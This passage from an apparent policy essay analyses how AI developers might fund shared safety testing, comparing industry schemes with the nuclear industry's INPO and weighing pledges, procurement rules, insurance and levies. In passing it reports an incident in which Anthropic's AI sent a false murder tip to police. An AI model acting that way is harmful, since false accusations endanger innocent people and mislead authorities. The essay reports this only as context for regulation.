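| Amazon | Member | Did not sign | No | No reported position on SAFA |
| Meta | Member | Signed | No | Opposed a common body and drafted the accord |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Outside | Signed | No | Proposed that rivals review each other's models |
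| Nvidia | Outside | Signed | No | Opposed a common body and leads another alliance |
| Mistral (France) | Outside | Did not sign | No | Signed a French declaration on AI safety |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot (China) | Outside | Did not sign | No | No reported position on these schemes |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are involved in all three. SAFA's membership rules are still undecided. 李 reports that its standards could later apply to Meta and developers of open models if their models became capable enough.

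Elon Musk's company xAI is not in the FMF, but Musk supports outside review. *Elon Musk says OpenAI, Anthropic, and rival labs should review frontier AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a proposal for leading companies to talk every few weeks and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. Musk wants the government to act only if a company ignores a problem that the others have found. If companies shared access only with those that shared in return, nobody could benefit for free. However, each would have to show competitors its unreleased products, which the FMF's members do not do.

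According to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the accord after a conversation with the speaker of the House, then circulated a draft that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped promote. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

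Meta has agreed to hire its own auditor, so it is not just leaving the cost of testing to others. If it expects a common body to slow it down or favour its rivals, it would expect any money in the pool to harm it, and a promise that everyone else will pay would not change its mind. Reluctant companies can also join a rival group. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported in July that more than 30 companies had joined Nvidia's alliance. By early August it had over 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

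All the members and signatories of the three American schemes are American. Chinese developers are unlikely to join the FMF because it works to stop Chinese companies from copying its members' models, although its published membership criteria don't mention nationality. A broader declaration is easier to sign. In November, Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement.

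The spending record fits the example, though other explanations are possible. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum seven months after the AI Safety Fund began, and the Forum does not list either as a supporter of the fund. This is weak evidence of free-riding, because both companies pay dues to the Forum, and the fund had already raised its money when they joined. Anthropic is a better example. It would prefer pooled or government funding, but it plans to invest far more in its partnership with Accenture than the industry has pooled so far.

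The main obstacle to shared testing may be the wait, which could cost a developer more than its financial contribution. A company with \$48 billion in annual revenue takes in about \$3.7 billion every four weeks. If it waited four weeks for a test and lost 1% of that period's revenue to a rival that launched first, it would lose \$37 million. Under the AI Assessment Fund's formula, the same company would pay \$7.5 million a year if its capital spending were \$15 billion.

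### How nuclear operators pay for inspections

American nuclear operators have sustained a voluntary safety body for more than 45 years. Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that year. Members' dues pay for it. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

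INPO sends inspectors to members' plants, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. According to slides from the think tank CSIS, the industry helps develop the standards but INPO has the final say. INPO keeps its reports confidential. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can escalate the problem to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. Some members resisted in the first five years, but INPO gained more authority after a review by senior executives.

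Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident costs more than the operator's private insurance covers, every other operator has to help pay. Reddy, who has applied the Act's lessons to AI, argues that this gave each company a stake in the others' safety. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, and a plant's INPO rating affects its premium. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

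Members also get more reliable plants. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about \$10 million, so avoiding one could offset some of a utility's dues.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) provides compulsory oversight alongside INPO. In 1991, the congressional watchdog GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections, but the NRC had sometimes not issued a safety warning because INPO had already sent one. The NRC and INPO have since grown closer. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety, and a former NRC official told Camacho that the commission has in effect delegated some oversight of training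 to INPO.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, which is a reason to treat his praise with caution. Every plant has been overseen by both INPO and the NRC, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. Ellis, who once ran INPO, called self-regulation "not sufficient" in a presentation at Stanford. According to Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for oil drilling after the 2010 spill, but only as a supplement to government regulation.

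### What AI developers lack

Developers already pay dues to a common body, but they lack most of the other conditions that helped INPO. The utilities of 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could help a plant in another state without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers around the world, and an inspector on loan from one developer would see a rival's next product.

AI developers also have less of a stake in each other's safety than nuclear plant operators do. A disaster caused by one company's model might lead to a ban on every company's models, or it might send that company's customers to its competitors. Developers don't have to help pay for each other's disasters, and many insurers would rather exclude AI from their policies altogether. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is less likely to improve the developer's product than an INPO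 inspection is to improve a power plant.

The largest difference is the regulator, because CAISI has no statutory authority over developers. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false murder tip to the police, the administration's AI task force said that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that this came only weeks after the president approved a voluntary system. Such a warning may persuade companies to cooperate for a while, but it does not provide permanent inspectors or clear penalties.

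Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one was in INPO's supplier programme in April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not yet seen the benefits of membership or faced an insurer who expects it. New frontier AI developers can appear much faster than new nuclear utilities.

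Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful after studying aviation and nuclear power. They argue that groups such as the FMF can make good use of developers' expertise and resources. This is reasonable for sharing methods and warnings, but the nuclear case gives less support for a body that has to stop a competitor's launch without backing from an insurer or regulator.

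### Pledges that take effect together

Conditional pledges are the quickest remedy because they need no law. The three companies planning SAFA could each pledge several years' funding that takes effect once a fourth company joins. In the six-developer example, each payer loses \$1 million if three pay but gains \$2 million if a fourth does too. Microsoft is the obvious company to ask, since its chief executive endorsed the original idea.

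The threshold could be an amount of money instead of a number of companies. This would guarantee a useful budget but give large developers more power. In the earlier example of a five-member fund, the two largest members each supplied 39% of the money, so either could block the fund if the threshold were above about 61% of the full amount. A threshold of 60% would let the fund start without one of them if all the other members joined.

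A company that expects to lose from common testing will not sign a pledge to fund it, and a pledge that took effect only once DeepSeek signed would probably never take effect. But a pool can test an open-weight model without its developer's money or permission. Testing ten such models a year for four dangers, at \$250,000 per danger for each model, would cost \$10 million. The leading American developers could afford that even if the developers of those models paid nothing. The tests would still come too late to delay a release, because anyone could already download the model.

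### Requirements from buyers and insurers

A large customer can make free-riding expensive by refusing to buy untested models. If the US government required a recognised test for its contracts, the developer in the example would do better to join the pool if it expected to earn more than \$7 million a year from those contracts. The requirement would also apply to foreign companies selling to the government. The government should accept equivalent tests from outside the pool, so that members could not use the requirement to exclude a competitor.

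Open-weight models are harder to cover because a customer can download one without signing a contract with its developer. The government could instead require a test from the company that hosts the model or builds a service with it. But if the first host pays for the test and the results are public, its competitors can use them for free. A small fee on every host that sells the model to the government would spread the cost.

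Insurance could work in a similar way, though making developers liable for each other's disasters would not be enough. Suppose each of six developers had to pay \$500 million after a disaster at any of them, and each had a one in a thousand chance of causing one in any given year. The expected cost to each would be about \$3 million a year. If a \$6 million testing fund halved the risk, each would save \$1.5 million, or only 25 cents for every dollar in the fund. The developers would have a reason to watch each other, but each would still do better by letting the others pay for the testing.

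Requiring developers to have insurance would change this if insurers refused to cover companies without good tests. Governments would first have to persuade insurers to offer the cover. Even then, a foreign laboratory that published a model for free and did no business in the country could ignore the requirement.

### Compulsion and its limits

A law can require every developer it covers to pay, whatever other developers do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants the US government to test models and inspect every developer its proposed law would cover. Lawfare published a proposal for a federally supervised self-regulatory body that would have binding rules and could build on the FMF. In November, California unveiled proposals that include independent monitors for AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and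 Ford, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has also considered making its accord binding.

A state can compel foreign companies to contribute as well. New York's levy under the RAISE Act does not depend on where a developer is based. But a state has little power over a laboratory that puts its model online from abroad and sells nothing locally. Legislators could place duties on the cloud companies that host such a model, though people could still run it on their own computers.

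This limit matters more for delays than for payments. American developers could afford a levy that also paid for testing Chinese open models. They would be much less willing to hold back their models for a month while a comparable foreign one was already available. Lawmakers would need a good reason to believe that waiting would still prevent harm before requiring such a delay.

Governments can free-ride too. British taxpayers fund an institute whose published findings about American and Chinese models are useful in every country, including those that spend nothing on testing. Several governments could agree to charge any large developer that sold in their markets, which would reach more companies than a levy in one country. They might need a conditional pledge of their own, since each would prefer that another government start charging first.
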